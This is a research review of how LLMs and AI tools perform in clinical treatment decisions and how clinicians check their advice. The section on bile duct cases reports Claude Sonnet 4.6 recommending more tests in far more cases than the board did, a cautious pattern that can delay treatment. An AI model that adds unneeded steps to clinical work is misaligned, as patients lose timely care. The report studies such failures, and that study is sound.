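Gemini 2.5 also did badly on the rarest decision. The board recommended surgery or a similar procedure for nine patients, and Gemini matched the board's recommendation for only three of them. For the other six, it recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it. If a procedure could have cured any of those six patients, following Gemini's recommendation would have denied them that chance. These errors barely affected the overall score of 85 percent because only nine of the 300 patients were in this group.

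MedGemma's most common error was overtreatment. For 84 patients, the board recommended only monitoring, but MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for more than half of them. Two senior board members, who did not know which model had made each recommendation, rated 2.3 percent of Gemini's recommendations harmful, compared with 12.3 to 14.7 percent of MedGemma's, depending on its settings. The raters belonged to the board whose decisions served as the standard, so they may have been too hard on plans that differed from their own.

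Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score in Aachen mostly reflects cautious recommendations. It recommended more tests in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in five and the board in three. Claude's recommendations for more tests account for 19 of its 22 disagreements with the board. Recommending more tests is much less dangerous than recommending the wrong operation, although unnecessary tests can delay treatment. Palzer and colleagues did not establish whether the tests would have changed any plans.

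The board sent four bile duct patients to surgery against GPT-5.4's advice. Surgeons removed the whole tumor in two of them, and both were still alive at the time of the report. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumor. One of these patients had serious complications, and both have since died. If doctors had followed GPT-5.4, two patients would probably have missed a potentially curative operation, and two would have avoided a futile one. Four patients are too few to show whose judgment was better, but outcomes like these are more informative about a disagreement than the concordance figure is.

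The Aachen board discussed these patients in 2022 and 2023, so the models' training data may have covered treatments and trials that the board did not know about. The researchers also entered all the cases into one long chat for each model, so earlier cases may have influenced the answers for later ones.

### Sarcoma, digestive cancers and blood cancers

Sarcomas are rare cancers of soft tissue and bone, and their treatment depends heavily on the order of surgery, radiation and drugs. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the registration letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma. Two experts scored several parts of each recommendation against the tumor board's, and GPT-4o averaged 0.81 out of 1. It got the sequence of treatment wrong in 23.2 percent of cases and chose an unsuitable drug regimen in 28.1 percent of the 64 cases where the experts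 scored the regimen.

The experts found that GPT-4o had invented a clinical fact in only two of 138 cases, but one of these errors changed the treatment it recommended. It wrongly assumed that a patient had already had surgery, so it recommended adjuvant radiotherapy, which follows an operation, when the patient's treatment was neoadjuvant, which means before an operation. Readers could not detect these errors from the average score of 0.81. To catch the surgery error, a doctor would have to notice that the patient had not had the operation.

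In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) and a tumour board against German guidelines. They gave the model the relevant guidelines and 30 cases of pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer in which surgeons had already operated. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. The model's majority answer over three attempts fully matched the guidelines in 21 cases, and the board's decision also fully matched them in 21.

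The model and the board each matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. Both matched them in 17 cases, only the model in four, only the board in four, and neither in five. If the researchers had used the board as the only standard, they could have marked the model wrong in the four cases where only the model matched the guidelines.

GPT-5.4 departed from the guidelines' main treatment strategy in 14 of its 90 individual answers. Six recommended too much treatment, six recommended too little, and two gave no clear recommendation. The most common problem was choosing between further treatment and surveillance when the guidelines allow some discretion. GPT-5.4 matched the guidelines for all ten patients with stage I cancer but for neither of the two with stage IV. The study was small and used one surgeon's reading of the guidelines as the standard, so these figures only roughly indicate how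 the model would perform elsewhere.

The largest test of this kind this year was of HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) reported in August that HemaGuide agreed with the board at a second hospital in 81.8 percent of 555 cases. HemaGuide first turns the patient's documents into a structured summary, then sends the case down one of three routes, which use guideline flowcharts, similar past cases or genetic findings. The developers tried it with six LLMs, most of them from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5 mini and several open models.

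HemaGuide draws on more than 2,000 earlier tumor board discussions, so it might copy those boards' habits. That makes the result at a second hospital more valuable than another test at the first would have been. The 555 cases also covered 47 blood cancers and related diseases, so giving the same answer each time is unlikely to explain the result, though the article doesn't give the mix of treatments. The researchers then ran HemaGuide for a month on 64 new cases in a silent trial, which had no effect on care, and agreement was 82.8 percent. They found invented facts in 2 of 664 cases.

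These are strong results. But HemaGuide disagreed with the second hospital's board in about 101 cases, and the article doesn't break these down by seriousness. A hospital would need to know whether the disagreements were mostly between two acceptable drugs or included treatments that could have killed someone.

*Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used data from real cancer meetings to compare single agents with groups of agents. Agents that had specialist roles and talked to one another came closer to the experts' decisions. This result is more favorable to debate among agents than the audit by Zhu and colleagues, in which discussion sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. The two findings are compatible, because discussion may make a group of agents better at reproducing a consensus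 but worse at preserving a correct dissenting view.

### Heart teams and blocked arteries

Heart teams often decide how to treat narrowing of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. A surgeon can bypass the narrowed sections, a cardiologist can open them with stents inserted through a catheter, or the patient can rely on medication alone. Mola, Yıldırım and Gül (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making*, tested two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, on 128 such cases from a hospital in Ankara.

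| Heart team's choice | Patients | o1 agreed | GPT-4o agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | 100 | 82 | 43 |
| Stents | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Drugs alone | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 128 | 89 (70%) | 54 (42%) |

The team chose bypass in 78 percent of cases, so a program that always answered "bypass" would have agreed with it more often than either model did. The kappa values were 0.17 for o1 and 0.03 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's agreement was barely better than chance. Bypass was so common because of the way the hospital refers patients. Its heart team doesn't usually see the simpler cases, and the patients it does see tend to have several diseased arteries, for which surgery is often the best choice.

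Neither model identified any of the 12 patients whom the team wanted to treat with drugs alone. The o1 model never recommended drugs alone, yet the study reports an accuracy of 90.6 percent for that option, because the model was right not to recommend it for the other 116 patients. A vendor could truthfully quote that number without revealing to a buyer that the software had missed all 12.

The mistakes could have been deadly. One of the 12 was a 64-year-old man with a very weak heart, severe lung disease and leukemia. The team judged surgery too risky, but both models recommended a bypass. Another was an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and a weak heart, for whom o1 recommended stents and GPT-4o a bypass. GPT-4o also made the opposite error, recommending only drugs for a 68-year-old woman with a long 90 percent narrowing in the main artery at the front of the heart. The researchers say this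 advice has no basis in guidelines or standard practice.

The models worked from written findings and could not examine the angiograms, which are X-ray images of the arteries. A surgeon checks these images to see whether the vessel beyond the blockage can take a graft. Without them, a model may recommend an operation that the anatomy rules out.

*Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* (Migliaro, Celotto and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 137 patients in Rome, with bypass surgery and stents as the only options. The study excluded patients whom the heart team had assigned to drugs alone, so it couldn't reveal the failure seen in Ankara. The team chose bypass surgery for 74 patients and stents for 63. GPT-4o agreed in 65 percent of cases (kappa 0.276). It matched 82.4 percent of the bypass decisions but only 44.4 percent of the stent decisions,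 recommending surgery for the other 35 stent patients.

GPT-4o leaned toward stents in Ankara, where it recommended them for 54 of the 100 bypass patients, but toward surgery in Rome. The Rome researchers gave it standard scores for surgical risk and for the complexity of the blockages, and they described the arteries in more detail. The patients and the wording of the question also differed. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a model's bias in someone else's study will be the same on the hospital's own cases.

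Migliaro and colleagues mention an earlier study that found 82 percent agreement on similar decisions with an older version of GPT-4. They argue that even that level of agreement would fall short of what people normally expect from a medical device.

### Raw reports and prepared summaries

In most of these studies, the model received a summary that somebody had prepared. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using the cases of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis at a heart center in Berlin. The heart team had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and a catheter valve for 56. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 (2022) to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025).

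In one version of the test, the researchers gave the models the original text of each patient's two most recent discharge letters and of the reports on the coronary arteries, heart ultrasound and CT scan. In the other, they gave the models a short summary, written by physicians, of the facts that matter for the decision. The researchers ran both versions with and without a summary of the European valve guideline, and asked each question ten times.

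With the original reports alone, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22 across the models, so even the best had little agreement with the heart team beyond chance. With the physicians' summaries and the guideline text, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. The best model now agreed with the heart team reasonably well, but the worst still did no better than chance. These figures can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the guideline.

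The summaries also gave the models a large part of the answer. Physicians filled them in using a template that listed the patient characteristics in the heart team's own meeting form. Someone had already decided which facts mattered, found them in a pile of letters and discarded the rest. Finding and selecting those facts is much of the work hospitals want pathway software to do, and many errors enter at these steps, so a test that starts from such a summary misses them.

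Adding the guideline didn't prevent invented facts. In one case, PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, was given the original reports and the guideline text for a 56-year-old man with a very low surgical risk. It classed him as high risk because of severe frailty and previous heart surgery, though he had neither, and recommended a catheter valve. The heart team chose open surgery. As in the HER2 example, the software applied the guideline correctly to false information about the patient. GPT-3.5 gave opposite recommendations for the same 72-year-old woman on different attempts, even when given a prepared summary.

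None of the three heart studies used a model released after January 2025, so they are weak evidence about the software a hospital might buy today. The cancer studies are more current, but even their newest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have successors. Newer models would probably do better, although the Stanford test of record searches showed this year that they still have trouble with long records. Some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, have been tested on the OpenTumorBoard benchmark.

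A hospital should repeat the Berlin comparison with its own records before buying a product. If the product's agreement with the heart team falls sharply when it works from raw reports, staff will have to keep preparing the summaries, and it will save much less time than its vendor claims.

### From agreement to safety

High concordance with a board doesn't establish that software is safe, although vendors may present it as evidence of safety. The board may be wrong. Krollmann's board departed from the guidelines in 9 of 30 cases, although some of those departures may have been sensible. Boards also differ from one another. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several boards reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases and reached notably different conclusions about whether surgeons could remove the tumor.

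Suppose that every case has one right plan, that the board finds it 90 percent of the time, and that a model agrees with the board in 80 percent of cases. The model could be right only 70 percent of the time, if it agrees with the board on every case the board gets wrong. It could also be right 90 percent of the time, if it finds the right plan in all of those cases. An 80 percent concordance rate is therefore consistent with a model that is much worse than the board or one that is just as good.

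A tumor board and a model can agree because they share a mistake. If the case summary they both use leaves out a positive biopsy, both may recommend the same wrong treatment, and the researchers will count their agreement as a success.

Disagreements are often harmless. The model and the board may choose different but equally good drugs, or the model may recommend a scan that the board thought unnecessary. Concordance rates treat these disagreements the same as a recommendation for bypass surgery in a patient too ill to survive it. A product that agrees with the board in 75 percent of cases and otherwise recommends more tests may well be safer than one that agrees in 90 percent and otherwise recommends the wrong operation.

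The bowel cancer study shows that a model can fully agree with the board more often without giving safer advice. When the researchers raised MedGemma's temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, the share of recommendations that fully agreed with the board's rose from 57.0 to 62.3 percent. The number of harmful recommendations also rose, from 37 to 44, though this increase may be due to chance.

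Most of these studies are also too small to find rare dangerous errors. If researchers check n cases and find no harmful recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. That is about 10 percent after 30 cases and 1 percent after 300. At a hospital whose boards discuss 1,000 patients a year, Gemini 2.5's rate of 2.3 percent would mean about 23 harmful recommendations that doctors would need to catch.

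Doctors can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal its errors. Jo and colleagues examined the models' explanations in four cases and found them fluent and professional whether or not the recommendation matched the tumor board's. They advise checking each stated fact against the original report.

Concordance studies are a reasonable first test of a new product, because a hospital can run one in a few weeks with records it already has. Boards make mistakes, but they are usually the best standard available, and a product that often contradicts them on simple cases is probably not worth testing further. It is also somewhat reassuring that the models in these studies generally did well on straightforward cases, such as stage I cancers and tumors that surgeons could not remove, and did worse on cases that experts also find hard.

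This is a good argument for using agreement as a first screen, and a hospital can make the screen much stricter with little extra effort. It should compare the product's concordance with the concordance it would get by always giving the most common answer, and check the results for each treatment separately. It should also run every case several times from the original records. Most importantly, clinicians from outside the board should review every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, without knowing which plan came from the software. They should judge whether each plan was acceptable and whether it could have harmed the patient.

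A product that passes should then run silently on new cases, as HemaGuide did, because past cases can't show how it handles reports that are late, missing or amended after the meeting. A silent trial still doesn't test how doctors respond to the software's output, and they may correct its mistakes or be persuaded to accept them.

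## Experiments on how clinicians check AI advice

Researchers test whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes by showing them advice that is sometimes wrong. They usually take cases with known answers, alter some of the software's recommendations, and compare clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. The better experiments also have clinicians work without any advice, so that researchers can tell whether bad advice caused an error or the clinician would have made it anyway.

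### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

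The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did not lower scores on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points.

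The effect is large, but no group worked without AI. Some physicians might have missed the same diagnoses on their own, so the loss of useful help, rather than automation bias, may explain part of the gap. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. Either way, physicians did much worse when the chatbot was wrong, even though they had just learned to question such advice and were free to ignore it.

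Wrong AI advice can also mislead specialists with long experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
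|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories even without AI. Still, the initial run of correct suggestions was realistic, because users of good pathway software will also come to trust it before it makes a serious mistake.

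A pilot study this year used a commercial product and its own errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with software that marks suspicious areas. The software missed 14 of the cancers. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

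False alarms did not have the same effect. For the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers cleared them 39 percent of the time with AI and 21 percent of the time without it. In one of these cases, the software marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 percent, which may have reassured the readers.

The study had ten readers, and two-thirds of the cases in its test set were cancers, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary screening. But the pattern is worrying for pathway software, because omissions are also the hardest errors to spot in a summary of a patient's record.

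The AI advice in these experiments also contains far more errors than a hospital should tolerate. Qazi and colleagues made half the recommendations wrong for one group, whereas two board members judged 2.3 percent of Gemini 2.5's bowel cancer recommendations harmful. Frequent errors may make clinicians more alert, so errors that appear once in several weeks could be harder to catch.

Qazi's physicians also had more time per case, an average of twelve and a half minutes, than Basel's tumor board, which spends about five. Emely Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure in a pathology experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). A hospital could run a similar test by giving its own staff five minutes a case.

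### Weighing the help against the harm

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how correct AI advice helps physicians and how wrong advice misleads them. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers.

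Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Physicians adopted the LLM's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own correct answer 35.4 percent of the time when the LLM was wrong.

These two rates give a rough way to estimate when advice improves decisions:

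change in accuracy = 0.643 × P(doctor wrong, software right) − 0.354 × P(doctor right, software wrong)

Suppose the software is right in 80 percent of cases and its errors are independent of the doctor's. A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time alone would gain about 10 percentage points of accuracy (0.643 × 0.24 − 0.354 × 0.14). A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time alone would lose about one point (0.643 × 0.08 − 0.354 × 0.18).

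The calculation assumes that both doctors would follow the advice at the same rates, though the better one might well be more skeptical. It also counts every error equally, though a needless operation is worse than a needless scan. But it shows how the same product could help a small hospital and do slight harm at a leading cancer center. A vendor that tests its product on generalists should not expect the same gain from specialists.

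*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial in heart care. The trial tested AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with nine general cardiologists and the cases of 107 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Both could see the written reports and the original scans and heart tracings. A subspecialist then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

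| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant errors | 13.1% of assessments | 24.3% |
| Important content missing | 17.8% | 37.4% |
| Subspecialist preferred this assessment | 46.7% | 32.7% |

The error rates correspond to 14 patients when the cardiologists used AMIE and 26 when they did not. The cardiologists also reported that AMIE saved time in about half the cases but caused delays in 18.7 percent.

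The cardiologists reported that AMIE invented a fact of likely clinical significance in 6.5 percent of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify such inventions, but this evidence cannot establish that because the cardiologists could report only the inventions they noticed. Any they missed may be among the errors that remained in 14 assessments.

In one case, a heart MRI and an ultrasound gave different values for the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and AMIE wrongly concluded that one set of data must contain an error. Both measurements were accurate, but the patient had received treatment between the two scans, and AMIE had no access to the test dates. The cardiologist discovered this by going back to the chart and could not have learned it from AMIE's summary alone.

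The trial is good evidence that an LLM can help general cardiologists with unusual patients. But it measured the quality of written assessments, and no patient received care based on them. The patients, the cardiologists and the subspecialists who judged the answers all came from Stanford.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. In 82.2 percent of 5,264 assisted readings, pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis, and in 9.1 percent they changed a wrong one to a right one. In the other 8.7 percent, the diagnosis stayed wrong or became wrong. The researchers found that diagnoses improved more often than they worsened.

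Trials in general medicine have had mixed results. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnosis and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than either group, so the physicians who had it evidently didn't use some of its good advice. In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percent higher, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they took longer.

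### Alerts for heart valve disease

The strongest evidence that software can change treatment comes from a much simpler tool, messages that alerted clinicians when a patient's ultrasound suggested severe aortic stenosis. Each message also gave the guideline's recommendations for that patient. Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng (2025), in *Electronic Provider Notification*, randomly assigned 285 clinicians, who had 939 such patients, to receive the messages or continue as usual.

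Within a year, 48.2 percent of patients in the message group had a valve replacement, compared with 37.2 percent in the other group. The effect was greatest in women and in patients over 80. Patients in the message group survived an average of 12 days longer over the year.

The researchers selected patients with a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less, so some may have had a low gradient and only moderate stenosis. The longer survival suggests that the messages did more good than harm, but a cardiologist should still settle any conflict between the measurements before recommending a replacement valve.

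The larger ALERT trial covered 765 clinicians and 2,016 echocardiograms. Its main result was a win ratio, which researchers calculate by comparing patients in the alert group with patients in the usual-care group. The patient who has a valve procedure sooner wins or, if that doesn't decide it, the one who sees the heart team sooner. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* reports a win ratio of 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 1.54), or 127 wins for the alert group for every 100 losses. Within 90 days, 13.4 percent of the alert group had a valve procedure, compared with 9.6 percent of the usual-care group, and 22.7 percent saw the heart team, compared with 17.9 percent.

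The deaths are harder to interpret. The American College of Cardiology reports 43 deaths in the alert group, equal to 3.8 percent of its echocardiograms, and 18 in the other group, equal to 2.0 percent. One physician who reviewed the trial described mortality as slightly higher and the effect on clinical outcomes as not statistically significant. The trial was not designed to compare deaths, and it is hard to see how a message could cause so many in 90 days. Even so, a rate nearly twice as high needs an explanation, especially since Tanguturi and colleagues found longer survival.

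The alerts in this trial came from Tempus Next, and Cardiac Interventions Today reports that Tempus and the device maker Medtronic paid for the trial. A hospital can reasonably use these results to justify alerts for missed valve patients, but not software that chooses between open surgery and a catheter valve. An alert mostly draws attention to a measurement that the doctor can find in the ultrasound report within a minute, and neither trial tested what doctors do when an alert is wrong.

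### Explanations and citations

Regulators care whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and many people expect doctors to catch more errors if the software explains its advice. The best-known test of this expectation is a 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues, in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician also received three predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

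Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time at baseline, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Healthcare Dive reports that the normal model improved their accuracy, and that adding explanations improved it further. The biased model reduced their accuracy, and explanations did not significantly help.

Later research suggests that explanations of this type add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. With an added map of the areas that influenced the prediction, accuracy was 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Written explanations can be harmful. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree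 with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Links to sources seem a better safeguard, because a doctor can open them and check the answer. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each citation supported the LLM's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. The researchers then examined cases where the physician and the LLM disagreed.

| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw a supporting citation |
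|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong: adopted the LLM's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| LLM wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Citations helped physicians accept good advice, but physicians also gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation appeared to support a wrong one. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have read its sources less critically.

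The HER2 case would be an even harder test, because a doctor who checked the advice by opening the link to the superseded report would become more confident in the mistake.

### Confidence, judging first and training

Showing clinicians a confidence rating for the advice has produced a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians trained in AI on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light color. The accuracy rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

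The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, and a vendor could add the information fairly cheaply. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure and how much from the rating for each case.

The method may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. Three other LLMs have a fair chance of detecting a mistake that researchers insert into ChatGPT's advice, but they may be less likely to detect one that LLMs tend to make themselves, such as following an outdated guideline. If all three receive the first HER2 report without the amendment, they may all rate the wrong plan highly, and the doctor will see a green light. A hospital should test the signal on errors that its own product has made, including cases with missing documents.

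Another proposal is that doctors should record their own judgment before they see the software's, but this does not reliably make them stand by it. The physicians in Chanda's study did this for every question and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the LLM contradicted. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both did better than conventional resources. A hospital might still want doctors to record their judgment first, because it could then identify and review the cases where the software changed a doctor's mind.

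The evidence on training is weaker. The 20-hour course did not prevent the problem in Qazi's 2025 trial, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so we don't know whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Medical experience seems to help, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias.

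Of these remedies, confidence ratings have the best experimental support, though it comes from one trial of written cases. Explanations are popular but have the weakest support.

### Checking in a group

A tumor board should be harder to mislead than one doctor. If five members each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Boards do catch mistakes this way. In OpenTumorBoard's prostate case, for example, the radiation oncologist caught one.

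But many errors are visible to only one member of the board. A radiologist can check the scan but not the slide, and a surgeon may be unable to check either. In the HER2 case, the pathologist is the only member likely to open the laboratory's system. If she has a 50 percent chance of doing so, the board has a 50 percent chance of catching the error, however many members it has.

A clinician in a meeting may be less likely to catch an error in the summary than if she worked alone. She may assume that whoever prepared the case has compared the summary with the latest report, while everyone else assumes that she has. Pathway software could make this worse, because a tidy summary on the meeting-room screen looks as if a colleague has already checked it.

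Qazi, Dratsch, Chanda, O'Sullivan and their colleagues tested clinicians individually, so their experiments do not show whether tumour boards behave the same way. *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), cites two studies of boards that report fewer errors and higher agreement between professionals with AI support. Fewer errors would be a benefit, but a board could make fewer errors overall and still miss most of those the software introduces. Higher agreement is less clearly a benefit, because members who all read the same wrong summary would probably also agree.

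*The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) describes a protocol for evaluating the performance, safety and feasibility of one such system in two phases. Such an evaluation should include deliberate errors that only one specialty can detect, such as a superseded pathology report, a scan of the wrong side or a missing radiation dose.

A hospital could run a small version of this kind of experiment using simulated board meetings and old cases with planted errors. Half the boards would meet as usual. In the other half, the chair would name one person to check each source against the original before the meeting. If the second group caught many more of the errors, that would be good evidence that board members had been relying on one another to check, and the hospital would have a reason to add named checks to its sign-off rules.

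## Pilots, deployments and reported failures

Hospitals that try LLMs at tumor boards have often started with the written summary that opens each case. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board* (Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues) describes a workflow at Stanford in which staff use an LLM to prepare summaries that the board for lung and other chest cancers sees on screen during the meeting. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workflow is now part of that board's routine.

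Microsoft has developed a way to measure how often such summaries leave out something important.

### Microsoft's orchestrator and its TBFact score

Microsoft's healthcare agent orchestrator runs inside Teams, its chat and meeting program. A clinician types a request, and the coordinating program chooses the agents the case needs, passes results between them and records each step. A clinician can also call the PatientHistory agent on its own for a summary. It searches the notes for details such as the tumor's site, stage, markers and treatments, and arranges them in a dated timeline with links to the sources. Microsoft names Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Mass General Brigham among the institutions whose researchers are exploring the orchestrator.

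Blondeel and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, tested only this agent. Two good summaries can state the same facts in different words and order, so the researchers developed a score called TBFact that compares facts instead of wording. An LLM breaks the agent's summary and a clinician's summary into single claims and rates each claim's importance as high, medium or low. It then checks whether the other summary supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. Recall is the share of the clinician's facts that the agent included, and precision is the share of the agent's facts that the clinician included.

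The agent captured 94 percent of the high-importance facts, but this figure counts facts that it captured only in part. Its recall was 0.84. The researchers call that a strict score that counts only full matches, yet they also say that partial matches earn half a point. If the 0.84 includes half points, the agent fully captured only about 74 percent of the important facts:

full + partial = 0.94

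full + (0.5 × partial) = 0.84

partial = 0.20, full = 0.74

A board needs all the important facts about a patient, and an agent that captures 94 percent of them can still miss at least one for most patients. If a patient has 20 such facts and the agent has a 94 percent chance of capturing each one independently, the chance that it captures all of them is 0.94²⁰, or about 29 percent. At 84 percent per fact, it would be about 3 percent.

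The patients in the study had fewer important facts, about 11 each on average. If each of 11 facts had a 94 percent chance of being included, about half the summaries would be complete. If the chance were 84 percent, about 15 percent would be complete. Omissions probably cluster in difficult records, so the true shares of complete summaries are likely to be higher.

The agent rarely made things up. The researchers found support in individual patient notes for 96.3 percent of its claims. Most of the others were inferences from several notes, such as that the patient had had more than one operation. But the agent included about 61 facts per patient, compared with the clinicians' 22. Some of the extra facts may be useful, though a busy board is less likely to check a long summary than a short one.

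The test was also easier than a real meeting in one respect. Before scoring, the researchers removed about a quarter of the facts that people had mentioned at the tumor boards, such as a patient's report of fatigue during a cycle of chemotherapy, because the available records didn't contain them. Penalizing the agent for missing these facts would be unfair, but the board still needs them, so someone who knows the patient should present the case.

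An LLM made all of these judgments. It agreed with medically trained reviewers in 88 percent of cases on whether a text supported a claim, but in only 60 percent on exactly how important a claim was. Blondeel and colleagues advise treating the scores as a guide to direction and combining them with human checks. The scores are best suited to comparing versions of the same product. For example, when the researchers replaced generic instructions with ones written for tumor boards, recall of important facts rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A hospital that rewrites the instructions could raise or lower recall by as much.

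### What clinicians made of the summaries

*A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* (2026) reports a test in an environment that Mayo Clinic controlled. The orchestrator summarized past breast, liver and brain cancer cases using up to 1,000 of each patient's most recent notes. Five physicians returned 57 survey responses, with average scores above 2.8 out of 4 for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and safety. They could ask the software about missing details, so some ratings may reflect its answers as well as its summaries.

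Reviewing one of the software's summaries took oncology fellows an average of 13.57 minutes less per patient than writing their own. Some already knew the cases, which may have made the review faster. The comparison also favors the software if the fellows reviewed its summaries without reading the chart, which they had to read to write their own.

The physicians liked having links to the sources, but some links were unreliable or didn't lead to the primary document. This is a serious weakness when the record is full of copied text. If the summary in the HER2 case linked to a clinic letter that repeated the first result, a doctor who followed the link would see that result again instead of the amended pathology report. The researchers conclude that their findings don't establish clinical safety or readiness for routine use.

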